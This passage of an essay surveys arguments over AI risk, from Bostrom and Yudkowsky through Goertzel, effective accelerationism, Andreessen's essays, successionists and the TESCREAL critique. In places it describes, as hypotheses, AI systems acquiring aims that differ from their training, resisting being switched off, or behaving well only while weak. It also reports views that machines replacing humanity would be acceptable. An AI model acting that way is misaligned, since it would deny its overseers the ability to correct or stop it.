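The second half of the definition makes it transhumanist. Bostrom counted it as an existential catastrophe if people survived but never became posthuman, and he listed a permanent halt to technological progress as one way this could happen. If Joy's relinquishment had succeeded, it might therefore have been a disaster by Bostrom's definition. He presented an early version of the paper to nanotechnology enthusiasts at a Foresight gathering. Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios* quotes him as saying that the paper found a "substantial probability" of such a catastrophe, though he said gloom was not the point.

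Bostrom argued that bans could not be the main defence, because nobody can fully enforce a ban on a profitable technology. Imperfect enforcement may be acceptable for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, since a few violations do only a little harm, but a single violation is enough to cause disaster if a weapon can copy itself in the wild. Governments and funders can, however, influence which inventions come first. He therefore proposed "differential technological development", which meant delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people against the dangerous ones.

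In biology, for example, he recommended faster work on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and slower work on the agents of biological warfare. Suppose scientists will eventually discover both a way to make influenza far more contagious and a way to produce a vaccine against any new strain within weeks. If the contagion method comes ten years earlier, then for ten years a small group could start a pandemic that nobody could stop. If the vaccine method comes first, that period may never occur, even though people end up with the same two technologies. Kurzweil and Joy's joint article of 2005 made much the same recommendation.

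The idea is harder to apply when a single discovery serves both purposes, as much of virology does. It also did not lead Bostrom to recommend slowing AI in 2002. He thought that superintelligence was worth having early, since it could help people defend themselves against nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make a superintelligence safe. This is very close to Yudkowsky's reasoning in the plan of 1999. To get from there to a slower approach to AI, one has to add that learning to control a superintelligence may take longer than building one, and that people can do a useful part of the work beforehand. Control is then the vaccine, and it should come first. (Bostrom later wrote papers on how much a delay would cost, and they do not all point the same way.)

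### An exception for inventions without a second attempt

Someone who accepts these arguments, as Yudkowsky does, favours nearly all technology but opposes rushing a few inventions. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he says that technophiles are still more or less right about the harm regulation does, and he describes the opponents of steam engines and vaccines much as he did when he was young. He makes an exception for an invention whose first serious failure would kill everyone.

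It is not obvious which inventions fall under the exception. In the comments on the copy of *Raised in Technophilia* on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, a reader named Lara Foster doubted that nanotechnology belonged there. She expected a nanotechnology accident to poison a water supply and kill several thousand people, after which governments would regulate the field heavily. Another reader answered that a machine able to copy itself every six minutes would become about a thousand machines in an hour and a million in two, which leaves little time for regulation. Foster asked why anyone would design a machine that could feed on any material it touched. She was more worried about a superintelligent AI, because people might trust it until it was too late to correct. Much of the case for the exception depends on whether a smaller disaster would come first and serve as a warning.

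Yudkowsky's record is a reason for care in granting exceptions. He gave 2010 as the probable deadline for building a superintelligence before nanotechnological weapons arrived, but no such weapons had appeared by then. Anyone with enough money and talent who followed his plan would have rushed to build a superintelligence, with no idea how to control it, to escape a danger that was not close. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions how much weight people should give to his forecasts of AI risk, though its author later said that the overall claim about deference needed either a fuller defence or removal. The failed forecast barely weakens the argument about irreversible mistakes, which does not depend on dates. But it shows that a sincere and clever person can be wrong about which irreversible mistake is imminent, and that acting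 on the error could have been worse than doing nothing.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

The best-known objection from within the movement came from Ben Goertzel, an adviser to the Singularity Institute. He was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. After some of the institute's supporters attacked his project online, he published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). The "scary idea", in the version that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) reprinted, is that anyone who succeeds in building advanced AGI is "highly likely to cause an involuntary end to the human race".

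Goertzel complained that he could not find a clear written argument for this, so he put one together himself. In his version, quoted in the discussion thread *Ben Goertzel*, somebody builds an AGI without a proof that it will be friendly. The AGI then probably improves itself very suddenly and probably becomes one of the many possible kinds of superhuman mind that would not keep humans around, because human values are complicated and most minds would not share them.

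He granted that the conclusion followed but rejected the premises. He argued that engineers would design a mind with people in view and teach it among people, rather than pick one at random from all possible minds. Human values have changed a great deal over history without losing all their worth, so he doubted that they were as fragile as the institute believed. He also expected researchers to work with weaker systems for a long time before any sudden leap, and thought that experimenting with those systems would teach them more about the ethics of AGI than theory alone. A mathematical proof, he pointed out, applies to the real world only under assumptions that somebody has to judge reasonable. He agreed that AGI carried significant risks.

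One reader replied that Goertzel had misunderstood the point about fragile values. The institute's main worry was that even roughly human values are very hard to put into a machine, and that programmers who underestimate the difficulty will settle for crude shortcuts. Others accepted Goertzel's complaint about the missing argument, and within three days a reader had posted a list of what the institute ought to publish. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* eventually supplied much of what was missing.

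Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) began *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* with the views they shared. Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, proposed that they both thought involuntary death was bad and avoidable, and that technology could enhance humans. Goertzel also accepted that an uncontrolled "intelligence explosion" could destroy everything people value. A reader then asked whether Goertzel was almost certain that his own design would lead to a good intelligence explosion, or whether he accepted a real chance of disaster and could not see why that alarmed anyone.

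It was a fair question, because Goertzel had mostly attacked the claim that disaster was highly likely. Someone could agree with him, put the chance at 10 per cent, and still think it reckless to go ahead. His better argument was that work on weaker systems would reduce the chance before it mattered. Developers have since done years of such work. They have also trained their systems on enormous amounts of human writing, so the systems are far from random minds and can describe human values in detail. But Bostrom's 1998 point still applies, since a machine that can describe what people value may not act on it. And a system too weak to do much harm may behave well for reasons that would no longer hold if it were strong.

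### The 2025 book

For some years after 2002, Yudkowsky still hoped his institute would build a superintelligence. Reason (2007) reported that the institute's chief goal was to make sure any smarter-than-human AI would be friendly to people. He later became much more pessimistic, and in 2023 he wrote that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years or more. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, call for an internationally enforced halt.

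Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument on how companies make current AI systems. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a system performs well in training, but do not write its aims into it. The system may therefore end up with aims that produce good results in training and very different ones elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a superintelligence to a space probe, which nobody can repair after launch, and conclude that a superintelligence built by anything like present methods would kill everyone.

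Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, a scathing book review for the *New Statesman*, says that Yudkowsky now rejects the possibility that AI could ever share human aims. This overstates his position, since the prediction in the book's title depends on present methods and knowledge. MIRI said in a January 2024 strategy statement that it would be tragic if humanity never built smarter-than-human systems, and that it wanted people to build them once they knew how to do so safely.

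Watkins is more persuasive about what has stayed the same. He thinks Yudkowsky has always been writing "about and against death", and quotes what Yudkowsky wrote after his 19-year-old brother died in 2004, that no sentient being deserves death. Watkins means this as a criticism, and other critics go further and treat such caution as part of a transhumanist programme. But More shares this opposition to death, and he and Yudkowsky disagree about whether a superintelligence built soon would end death or kill everyone at once.

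Yudkowsky and Soares have suggested that people might use a halt to make themselves more intelligent by biological means, so that someone would be clever enough to solve the problem. Yudkowsky was already interested in this in December 2002, around the time of his reversal, when he wrote that he would gladly help research organisations to enhance human intelligence if someone provided a hundred million dollars a year and got around the legal problems with the FDA.

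## The accelerationist case: e/acc and techno-optimism

Effective accelerationists, or e/accs, regard a halt of the kind Yudkowsky proposes as a disaster in itself. Max More had reached a similar conclusion from what individual people want, above all not to die. The founders of e/acc started instead from thermodynamics. They asked what kind of future the laws of physics favour and concluded that people should help bring it about.

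### The founding posts

The idea took shape in audio conversations on Twitter, often at three or four in the morning, among five to twenty people. Two of them described it to the investor Marc Andreessen in early 2023. diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023) transcribes the discussion. Guillaume Verdon, the quantum computing engineer who posted as "Beff Jezos", said that the group had bonded over mocking effective altruists, AI safety and the "hall monitors" who wanted to control other people's lives. He said that thinking about the eventual death of the universe can make a physicist a nihilist, and that understanding the forces that produced life had pulled him out of nihilism. He also wanted to help talented friends who had lost hope after reading so much about AI catastrophe.

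Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* dates the first newsletter on the subject, by a user called "swarthy", to 31 May 2022. The fullest early statement appeared on 10 July, when Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, set out an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Matter with energy flowing through it tends to rearrange itself so as to capture more of that energy and disperse it.
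2. Living things do this well, and many copies do it better than one, so evolution is a special case of the same tendency.
3. Intelligence lets living things find resources much faster than evolution alone could.
4. Companies and states are larger organisms made of people. Capitalism moves resources to the most useful of them, so it is a form of intelligence too.
5. The universe therefore favours futures with larger and smarter civilisations.
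6. People should follow this "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

The first premise comes from the physicist Jeremy England. He proposed that matter under a steady supply of energy can settle into arrangements that absorb and disperse it unusually well. Verdon and his co-author Bayeslord, who also used a pseudonym, appeal to a result in statistical physics called the Crooks relation. In a simple form it reads:

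P(process) / P(exact reverse) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the entropy that the process produces, roughly a measure of how far energy has spread out, and k is a constant. A process that produces 10k of entropy is about 22,000 times as likely as its reversal, which is why eggs break but do not reassemble. But the formula compares a process only with its own reversal, so comparing two different futures also requires knowing how easily matter can reach each of them. Graphite is more stable than diamond at room temperature, yet diamonds last because their carbon atoms cannot easily rearrange themselves into graphite. The claim that the universe "exponentially favors" whichever future captures the most energy does not follow from the formula alone. The philosopher Émile Torres, in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, calls England's theory highly speculative and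 complains that Verdon writes as if it were established.

Something can also disperse energy quickly without being intelligent. A forest fire releases a forest's energy in days, much faster than a town that builds houses from the timber. Verdon could answer that a civilisation, unlike a fire, can look for more fuel when it runs out. That is plausible, but it is a claim about what clever organisms can do, and it no longer depends on a law of thermodynamics.

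The step about markets relies on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which equates the rate at which a population's average fitness rises with the variance in fitness. If half of an industry grows by 2 per cent a year and half by 10 per cent, the average growth rate is 6 per cent and the variance is 0.0016. The average then rises by about 0.16 percentage points in the first year, as the faster half becomes a larger share of the industry. If every firm grew by 6 per cent, the average would not change. Verdon and Bayeslord conclude that rules which make everybody act alike will stop a society from adapting. Verdon told Andreessen that American states had found a good response to Covid faster than China because each state tried its own policy.

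That example is debatable, since more than a million Americans died, but trying many things at once is often a good way to learn. However, fitness in Fisher's theorem means success in multiplying, and a profitable fraud can multiply as fast as a useful invention. The theorem also assumes that when one variant fails, the others carry on. Verdon accepted that more variance means "more potential for downside". If one variant killed the whole population, there would be nothing left for selection to improve.

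The argument's most serious problem is its final step, which infers what people should do from what the universe does. Torres calls this a fallacy that any undergraduate philosopher would recognise. A reader who commented under the *Notes* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because her body's nitrogen and phosphorus could nourish younger living things. The doctor could be right about the chemistry and still be wrong to refuse treatment. Some e/accs reply that it is futile to fight the universe. But a movement to promote the outcome is needed only if people could prevent it, in which case e/accs still have to give a reason not to.

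Verdon could supply the missing reason by saying that life and consciousness are valuable and that more of them would be better, which he seems to believe. By "accelerating effectively" he means climbing the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they use the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy, and he wants the "light of consciousness" to reach the stars. Many people in AI safety would agree with him. But an argument based on that value doesn't clearly favour haste, because someone who wants consciousness to last for billions of years might accept a few decades' delay to reduce the chance of losing it.

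Many supporters do not rely on the thermodynamic argument. The investor Nick Davidov told Dodds, in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, that for him e/acc meant curing the problems of progress with more progress. That claim rests on the historical record of technology, so refuting the thermodynamic argument would not affect it.

### Harmless, unstoppable or too powerful to regulate

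Defenders of e/acc make at least four claims about AI: that it is not dangerous, that nobody can stop it, that controlling it would concentrate power, and that it would be acceptable for it to replace humanity. They often switch between these claims during an argument, although some conflict.

Verdon has put the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe at "zero or near zero", according to Truthdig. Andreessen made a fuller case in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay of about 7,000 words that his venture capital firm, a16z, published in June 2023. He described AI as a computer program that people own and control, like any other technology. He argued that AI is not alive and has not evolved a drive to survive, so the idea that it will decide to kill people is a "category error". AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) also highlights this phrase.

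The argument that AI is dangerous does not depend on machines being alive. A chess program has no wish to survive, but it protects its king because it cannot win without one. A more capable system might resist being switched off for a similar reason. The two sides dispute whether people could control such a system, so Andreessen cannot settle that question by definition. He has a better point when he says that believers in catastrophe offer no test that could prove them wrong. Nobody can run an experiment on human extinction, but researchers can test whether AI systems pursue aims that nobody gave them or resist correction, and the results could count against either side.

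The *Notes* argue that nobody can stop AI because society is too complex to steer. Officials have poor information and use models simple enough for a person to understand, while society itself is chaotic. Verdon and Bayeslord add that more intelligent systems will statistically win out because they are better at finding resources. The complexity argument works well against detailed planning but less well against simple limits. Governments could not have planned the car industry, for example, but they did take the lead out of petrol. If AI were unstoppable, e/accs would also have little to fear from their opponents. Competition between companies and between countries is a stronger reason to expect a slowdown to fail.

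The worry about power is the most persuasive of the four, and one can share it without caring about the fate of the universe. Bayeslord said his worry began with a 2019 paper by Bostrom, "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which he summarised as a recommendation for world government, predictive policing and a "global panopticon". That summary is too strong. Bostrom was describing what it might take to stabilise a world in which small groups could easily cause mass destruction, and he did not endorse such measures outright. But Bayeslord was right that the paper's reasoning can lead to them. He had also watched Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who funded effective altruism and whom a jury later convicted of fraud, acquire political influence. The *Notes* point out that a hierarchy has no protection when the people at the top are corrupt.

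Many accelerationists therefore want developers to publish advanced AI systems freely, so that a thousand good ones can restrain a bad one. Torres compares this to the National Rifle Association's slogan about good guys with guns. The proposal depends on defence keeping up with attack. If one group used AI to design and release a lethal virus, the good behaviour of the other thousand systems would not undo the release, although they might speed up a vaccine. Competition can also concentrate power without any help from a regulator. A person familiar with the thinking of OpenAI's board told Dodds that when the directors tried to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, they mainly feared that he was centralising power and escaping oversight. (Vitalik Buterin's d/acc tries to keep power dispersed while favouring defensive technologies.)

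### Machines as heirs

The idea that AI could acceptably replace humanity is older than e/acc. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would inherit human culture as children do and carry it on without human genes. In *Robot* (1999) he said that people should give these descendants every advantage and bow out when they could no longer contribute. The computer scientist Hugo de Garis predicted in *The Artilect War* (2005) that "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines, would fight a war with "Terrans", who want to prevent it, and that billions would die. He was torn between the two but sided with the Cosmists.

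Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and reward), has given the view its most influential recent defence. In his 2023 talk "AI Succession", he urged people to prepare for the handover instead of resisting it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that humanity has no single authority that could agree on a course and enforce it, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that succession is inevitable, and suggested that people could choose to see the machines as offspring and take pride in them.

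Sutton's four steps support only a prediction, so the case for welcoming the outcome rests on the comparison with children. That comparison also gives reasons for caution. Most parents accept that their children will outlive them, but they would object to being killed by them, and their pride depends on how the children turn out. Human children also share their parents' nature, which makes them more likely to care about some of the same things, whereas a machine could inherit all of human knowledge without any concern for people.

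Verdon and Bayeslord profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that they do not care whether minds run on brains or on machines. They compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Earth was the centre of the universe, and add that humans would never have evolved if earlier species had prevented new branches. The analogy with evolution is less reassuring for species that live alongside a new one than for its ancestors. The Neanderthals died out after modern humans arrived, and the founders' debate on the podcast Moment of Zen included a segment on whether humans are now in the position Neanderthals were in before that arrival.

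Another difficulty is that the machines might not be conscious. The *Notes* dismiss this worry on the ground that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones, but nobody knows whether that is true. If it is false, the process Verdon wants to speed up could fill the galaxy with machines that experience nothing, which would be a catastrophe by his own standards. Torres points out that Bostrom also counts that outcome as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom and many other transhumanists would welcome non-biological minds, and they differ from Verdon mainly in how much they would do beforehand to make sure those minds were worth having.

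Most e/accs probably do not hold the successor view. One opponent of the movement estimated, based on informal surveys, that roughly 15 per cent of those who used the label in 2023 did. Others deny that the word "extinction" fits. Rohan Pandey, an AI engineer who supports e/acc, told Dodds that a change from biological people to machines would be evolution. That description might be fair if people changed gradually and by choice, but not if a company built something that displaced everyone else without asking them.

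### Andreessen's two essays

Andreessen, an investor who had co-founded the browser company Netscape, gave the movement money, fame and a version of the argument that left out most of the physics. His June 2023 essay treated fear of AI as the latest moral panic about technology. SiliconANGLE (2023) summarises him as believing that Luddites appear with every new invention. He divided advocates of regulation into "Baptists" and "bootleggers", terms that the economist Bruce Yandle took from the history of Prohibition. Baptists campaigned against alcohol because they thought it wicked, while bootleggers benefited from the ban because they sold alcohol illegally. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely fear AI, the bootleggers are executives who hope regulation will protect them from new competitors, and the bootleggers usually win.

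This is a useful warning about regulatory capture, in which established firms use regulation to shut out rivals. It suggests asking whether a proposed rule would cost a start-up more than a large firm. A licence that takes fifty lawyers to obtain would favour the large firm, while a rule that applied only to the few most expensive systems would not. But some Baptists were right that alcohol ruined lives even though bootleggers profited from the ban, and the scheme likewise does not show whether AI is dangerous.

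Andreessen also said that people who receive a salary or grants for spreading alarm about AI are probably bootleggers. According to Mother Jones, his own firm has invested in dozens of AI companies. By his standard he has a conflict of interest too, though a financial interest does not make either side wrong.

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, October 2023) made a broader case for markets as the main driver of human welfare. Andreessen argued that only technology can provide lasting growth, because population and natural resources have limits, and that free markets produce it best, because prices carry information that no central planner could collect. He called innovation in a market "inherently philanthropic", citing an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create and the rest goes to everyone else. He hoped that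 cheap energy and abundant intelligence would one day support 50 billion people or more.

Markets and technology have lifted an enormous number of people out of poverty, and anyone who proposes to slow them down should have to explain why. Fortune (2023) noted that the manifesto describes a never-ending upward spiral without mentioning centuries of market crashes. A more important omission is harm to third parties. Nordhaus measured how firms and their customers divided the gains from higher productivity. If a company keeps 2 per cent of the benefits of its inventions, it may also bear only a small part of any disaster they cause. Its owners can lose no more than they have invested, even though other people might die, so the company would then have too little reason to be careful.

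The manifesto's best-known claim is that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". Andreessen called deaths that a suppressed AI would have prevented "a form of murder", and his examples included disease, car crashes and pandemics. This is More's old argument about the unseen victims of delay, in its most aggressive form. More's rules told people to judge technological risks on the same basis as natural ones, but Andreessen counted only the deaths that delay would cause, not those that AI might cause.

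A columnist in Fortune (2023) replied by asking who was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine, and why the lives that AI might end were left out. The second question is the better one. Andreessen could reasonably answer the first by saying that a pause on the most capable general systems might well delay some cures, even if nobody intended it to. But if haste could also kill people, he would have to weigh those deaths against the deaths caused by delay, and by his own reasoning a reckless developer might also be a murderer. "Murder" is the wrong word in both cases because it involves an intention to kill. A legislator who delays a system because she believes it could kill millions is trying to prevent deaths. If failing to provide something that would have saved a life were enough, an investor who funded a dating app instead of a malaria vaccine would be guilty of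 murder too.

The charge came with a much longer list of enemies. Andreessen described a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" that went by names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He said that his enemies were bad ideas and not bad people, but then described the people who held them as suffering from resentment, bitterness and rage. Risk management includes an engineer's check that a bridge will stand up, and it's hard to see what that has in common with campaigning against economic growth, except that both can lead someone to oppose a project.

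### "Doomer" and "decel"

"Doomer" originally referred to what a person expects and "decel" to what a person wants, and the two need not go together. Shane Legg thought that making AI friendly would take longer than making it powerful, and then co-founded a company to build it. An official may want companies to test their systems for bias or fraud without expecting a catastrophe. According to Fortune, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, thinks that generative AI has no good use, for reasons that have to do with the large technology companies. An activist who wants a worldwide halt may disagree with all three. Accelerationists can apply both words to all of these people except perhaps Legg.

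Verdon has a theory that would justify this. He told Andreessen that slowing things down and seeking control are "the same goal", because a person who wants to control a system first has to reduce its variety. On this view, the forecaster, the official and the activist differ only in what they admit to. This claim about motives could be true of particular people, but Verdon would need evidence for each of them, and the label makes it easy to skip that step. The theory also fits some of its main targets badly. Yudkowsky eventually gave up his own hope of building a superintelligence and asked everyone else to stop as well, which is hard to explain as an attempt to control one.

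The attempt to dismiss Altman shows how quickly people can use a label like "doomer" to assign a motive. Dodds reports that within eight hours a young entrepreneur had called it the "doomer terrorist opening salvo", and Verdon said that nobody would trust doomers again. A person familiar with the board's thinking later told Dodds that existential risk had played little part in the decision.

The labels can also lead critics to spend time showing that they aren't against technology. In 404 Media's response to Andreessen's manifesto, the writer first explained that he was a fan of technology and predicted that people would call him a "decel" anyway. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* objects that the slogan "accelerate or die" leaves no room for anyone who wants to accelerate some things and not others. That group would include most transhumanists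 who worry about AI.

E/acc's founders have sometimes distinguished alignment work from the people they oppose. According to The New Atlantis, Bayeslord complained about people who said e/acc opposed work on aligning AI with human welfare. He called such work valuable "reliability engineering" and said he only wanted the "apocalyptoids" and the power-hungry to lose. Abuse has come from both sides. Verdon calls effective altruism a "death cult", and one businessman told Dodds that e/acc was a cult.

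### How large the movement is

Malcolm Collins, who campaigns for higher birth rates and had hoped to find allies, told Dodds that e/acc did not seem to have conferences, meetings or foundations. This was slightly unfair even then. Pandey had organised a gathering of about 65 people, including well-known founders and investors, and hundreds had gone to an e/acc club night in November 2023 that Verdon's company, Extropic, co-sponsored. According to Studio Dirt, Verdon had 67,100 Twitter followers around the time *Forbes* identified him. These numbers are respectable for an internet subculture but small for a political movement.

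In 2026 the AI researcher Katja Grace went further and suspected that e/acc "barely exists". She could name few prominent members, and the three or so she had met each held unorthodox views of their own. The movement as a whole seemed both to hope that very powerful AI would replace people and to believe that AI was too slow or unimpressive to be dangerous. She suggested that journalists wanted a colourful opponent for AI safety and that safety advocates remembered e/acc because it upset them, which together might have made the movement look more solid than it was. A recent documentary, *The AI Doc*, had given Verdon perhaps more screen time than any other optimist.

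The people who replied to Grace disagreed about what e/acc was. One called it a brief meme that had died. Others saw it as a backlash against AI safety, or against left-wing moralising, and said it had never tried to form a consistent worldview. Another believed that it was real but existed mostly online, and that the successor view was a more definite school of thought. Someone reasonably asked for an example of an e/acc who considered AI safe because it was slow. Grace's sample was small, and her readers mostly came from the side that e/acc attacks.

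The founders have partly confirmed the charge of vagueness. Bayeslord told Andreessen that they had been too busy to write long rebuttals, so they just published their principles. He added that being hard to pin down had turned out to reduce the "attack surface". Some supporters see this as a virtue. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023), written by an Extropian since the 1990s, welcomed e/acc as a framework that anyone could adapt, and said it was really about everything the old mailing lists used to discuss. Its writer was still only considering adopting the label, but had found no reason not to.

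Counting members may be the wrong way to measure e/acc's influence. The New Atlantis names Garry Tan, the president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, and Jim O'Neill, an investor and former government official, among those whose attention e/acc had caught. Andreessen put Verdon and Bayeslord at the top of his manifesto's list of "patron saints", but he also wrote that people will always be the masters of technology, which is hard to reconcile with Verdon's expectation that intelligence will leave biology behind. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* argues that e/acc and effective altruism both offer a thin philosophical justification for what the technology industry already wanted to do. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, similarly told Dodds that competition drives the major events in AI and that ideologies "don't really matter that much".

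If they are right, investors would have pushed and lobbied for speed without Verdon's help. E/acc gave investors a vocabulary and a sense of mission, and they may no longer need the name. In January 2026, around the time people were wondering whether e/acc was still active, Andreessen's firm reissued the podcast episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss the manifesto.

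## Views that reject the choice between the two camps

Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru see the dispute between accelerationists and AI safety advocates as a disagreement within one movement. They argue that both sides want superintelligent machines to carry "posthuman" minds across the galaxy, and that they disagree mostly about how carefully to pursue that goal. Torres and Gebru reject the goal itself. Several other groups also refuse to join either side, though they agree with one another on very little.

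### TESCREAL

Torres and Gebru began working together in late 2022, two years after Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Their drafts were full of long words ending in "-ism", so Torres made an acronym out of seven of them, as Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* explains:

- Transhumanism, which Torres calls the backbone of the bundle
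- Extropianism, the movement around Max More
- Singularitarianism, the belief that the Singularity will help to bring about a far better world
- Cosmism, which in Ben Goertzel's version looks forward to people merging with machines and uploading their minds to computers
- Rationalism, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's website LessWrong and tries to improve how people reason
- Effective altruism
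- Longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics

Part of the historical evidence is that the same people keep turning up. Torres notes in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* that Goertzel worked at Yudkowsky's institute and popularised the term "AGI", which he had got from a former employee, Shane Legg. Legg's company, DeepMind, got its first funding from the investor Peter Thiel through a conference Thiel had set up with Yudkowsky and Kurzweil. Another early investor, Jaan Tallinn, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter. So some of the same people funded both the development of advanced AI and warnings against it.

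Gebru and Torres set out the link to eugenics in a 2024 paper. They describe two waves, as Jaiswal (2025) summarises in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century and aimed to improve the population by controlling who had children. The second appeared in the 1990s, when genetic engineering raised the prospect of changing people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres place transhumanism in the second wave and say that it kept the old prejudices. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom mentioned the possibility that talented people would have too few children and that humanity would become a "less brainy but more fertile species", though he thought other developments would overtake this before it mattered. In the 1990s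 he had emailed the Extropians' list claiming that Black people were less intelligent. He apologised after Torres found the email, but Torres complains that he did not withdraw the claim.

These facts show that some leading transhumanists shared ideas and prejudices with eugenicists, but not that the two programmes are the same. Governments that adopted eugenics sterilised people by force, while the Extropians wanted each person to decide what to do with their own body. A belief about AI can also be true whatever else was believed by the people whose ideas led to it. Similarly, researchers now measure racial bias in AI systems using the statistics of correlation, which Galton worked out.

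Gebru and Torres's most practical argument, which does not depend on intellectual ancestry, is that nobody can design adequate tests for a system that is supposed to do anything, because nobody can list all its uses. Engineers can test a program that reads breast scans, for example, by giving it scans from patients whose diagnosis they already know. Gebru and Torres conclude that developers should build systems for defined purposes. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute DAIR, adds that the people building AGI use the language of "safety" to evade accountability for harming people now. Citation Needed gives hidden labour, biased algorithms and the erosion of artists' rights as examples of such harm.

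Yudkowsky and Soares also distrust such tests, but they disagree with Gebru and Torres about whether talk of extinction itself does damage. It does so only if the warnings draw attention or money away from present harms, which researchers can check.

Torres has tried to show that even people who want to halt AI share the old vision. The Truthdig article *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he isn't concerned about "being replaced by a better organism", only that "the organism won't be better". Yudkowsky also said he would sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to get godlike beings who cared about each other, but added that people do not face this choice. Torres concludes that Yudkowsky and Soares don't care whether our species survives. That goes too far, because a person can sacrifice something in a thought experiment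 and still care about it very much. Yudkowsky has also said he sees a case for letting people keep their present minds if they want to. But the quotations show that he has reasons for wanting a halt that many readers of his book would not share.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the label can help outsiders. Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that most people don't, such as that intelligent beings descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and equal laws. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as if they held them all, when an effective altruist, for example, can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

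Torres also argues that longtermists might sacrifice living people for the sake of trillions of unborn ones. Brennan replies that people who fear AI generally expect it very soon, so they can justify their concern without appealing to future generations. Torres worries more about climate change and longtermists worry more about AI, but Brennan sees this as a disagreement about which is more likely to kill people, and philosophy cannot settle that question.

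Torres has since narrowed the term "TESCREAList". In 2023 it meant anyone linked to more than one of the seven ideologies. In the later essay, a TESCREAList must believe that people ought to create a new posthuman species, though Torres notes that Gebru's interpretation may differ. This answers part of Brennan's objection, because it excludes effective altruists who only want to avoid a catastrophe. The narrower definition also makes it harder to maintain that "nearly everyone" in Silicon Valley shares the worldview, a claim Torres illustrates with an imaginary party but does not support with a survey. The history probably explains why DeepMind and OpenAI set out to build AGI. It explains less about companies that joined once there was money to be made, and Torres grants that Microsoft and Google want profit.

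*Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026), written with Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute, builds on this history. It tests the prediction that AI safety researchers will overlook harm to Black people if their field has inherited a narrow idea of whose welfare counts. Silva and Oduro used language models to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Safety grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the papers and overtook ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Only 11 per cent mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers.

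Part of this result follows from the definitions. The models had to put each paper into exactly one category. "Ethics" covered discrimination and "safety" covered misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, so a paper mainly about racial discrimination would count as ethics wherever it appeared. The shortage of passing mentions is more informative because the categories did not rule those out, but ordinary specialisation could explain it just as well as eugenics could.

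Silva and Oduro have better evidence about companies. The leading developers publish safety frameworks with thresholds at which they must add safeguards. Most of these frameworks have thresholds for weapons, hacking and loss of control but none for discrimination, though NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. A company could therefore keep every promise in its framework while selling a system that treated Black job applicants unfairly, although discrimination law might stop it.

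### Luddites by choice

Brian Merchant, whose book *Blood in the Machine* (2023) retells the Luddite rebellion of the 1810s, thinks the main question about a machine is who controls it and who gains from it. Suppose a program lets one illustrator do the work of four. The employer could dismiss three illustrators, keep all four on shorter hours at the same pay, or charge customers less. The program allows any of these outcomes, so the result depends on who has the power to decide.

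Hollywood film and television writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Under the contract that ended the strike, studios may not use AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit, and may not force writers to use AI. Writers may choose to use it if the company agrees. Like the Nottinghamshire knitters, the writers objected to particular uses of a machine, but they had a legal union and could strike.

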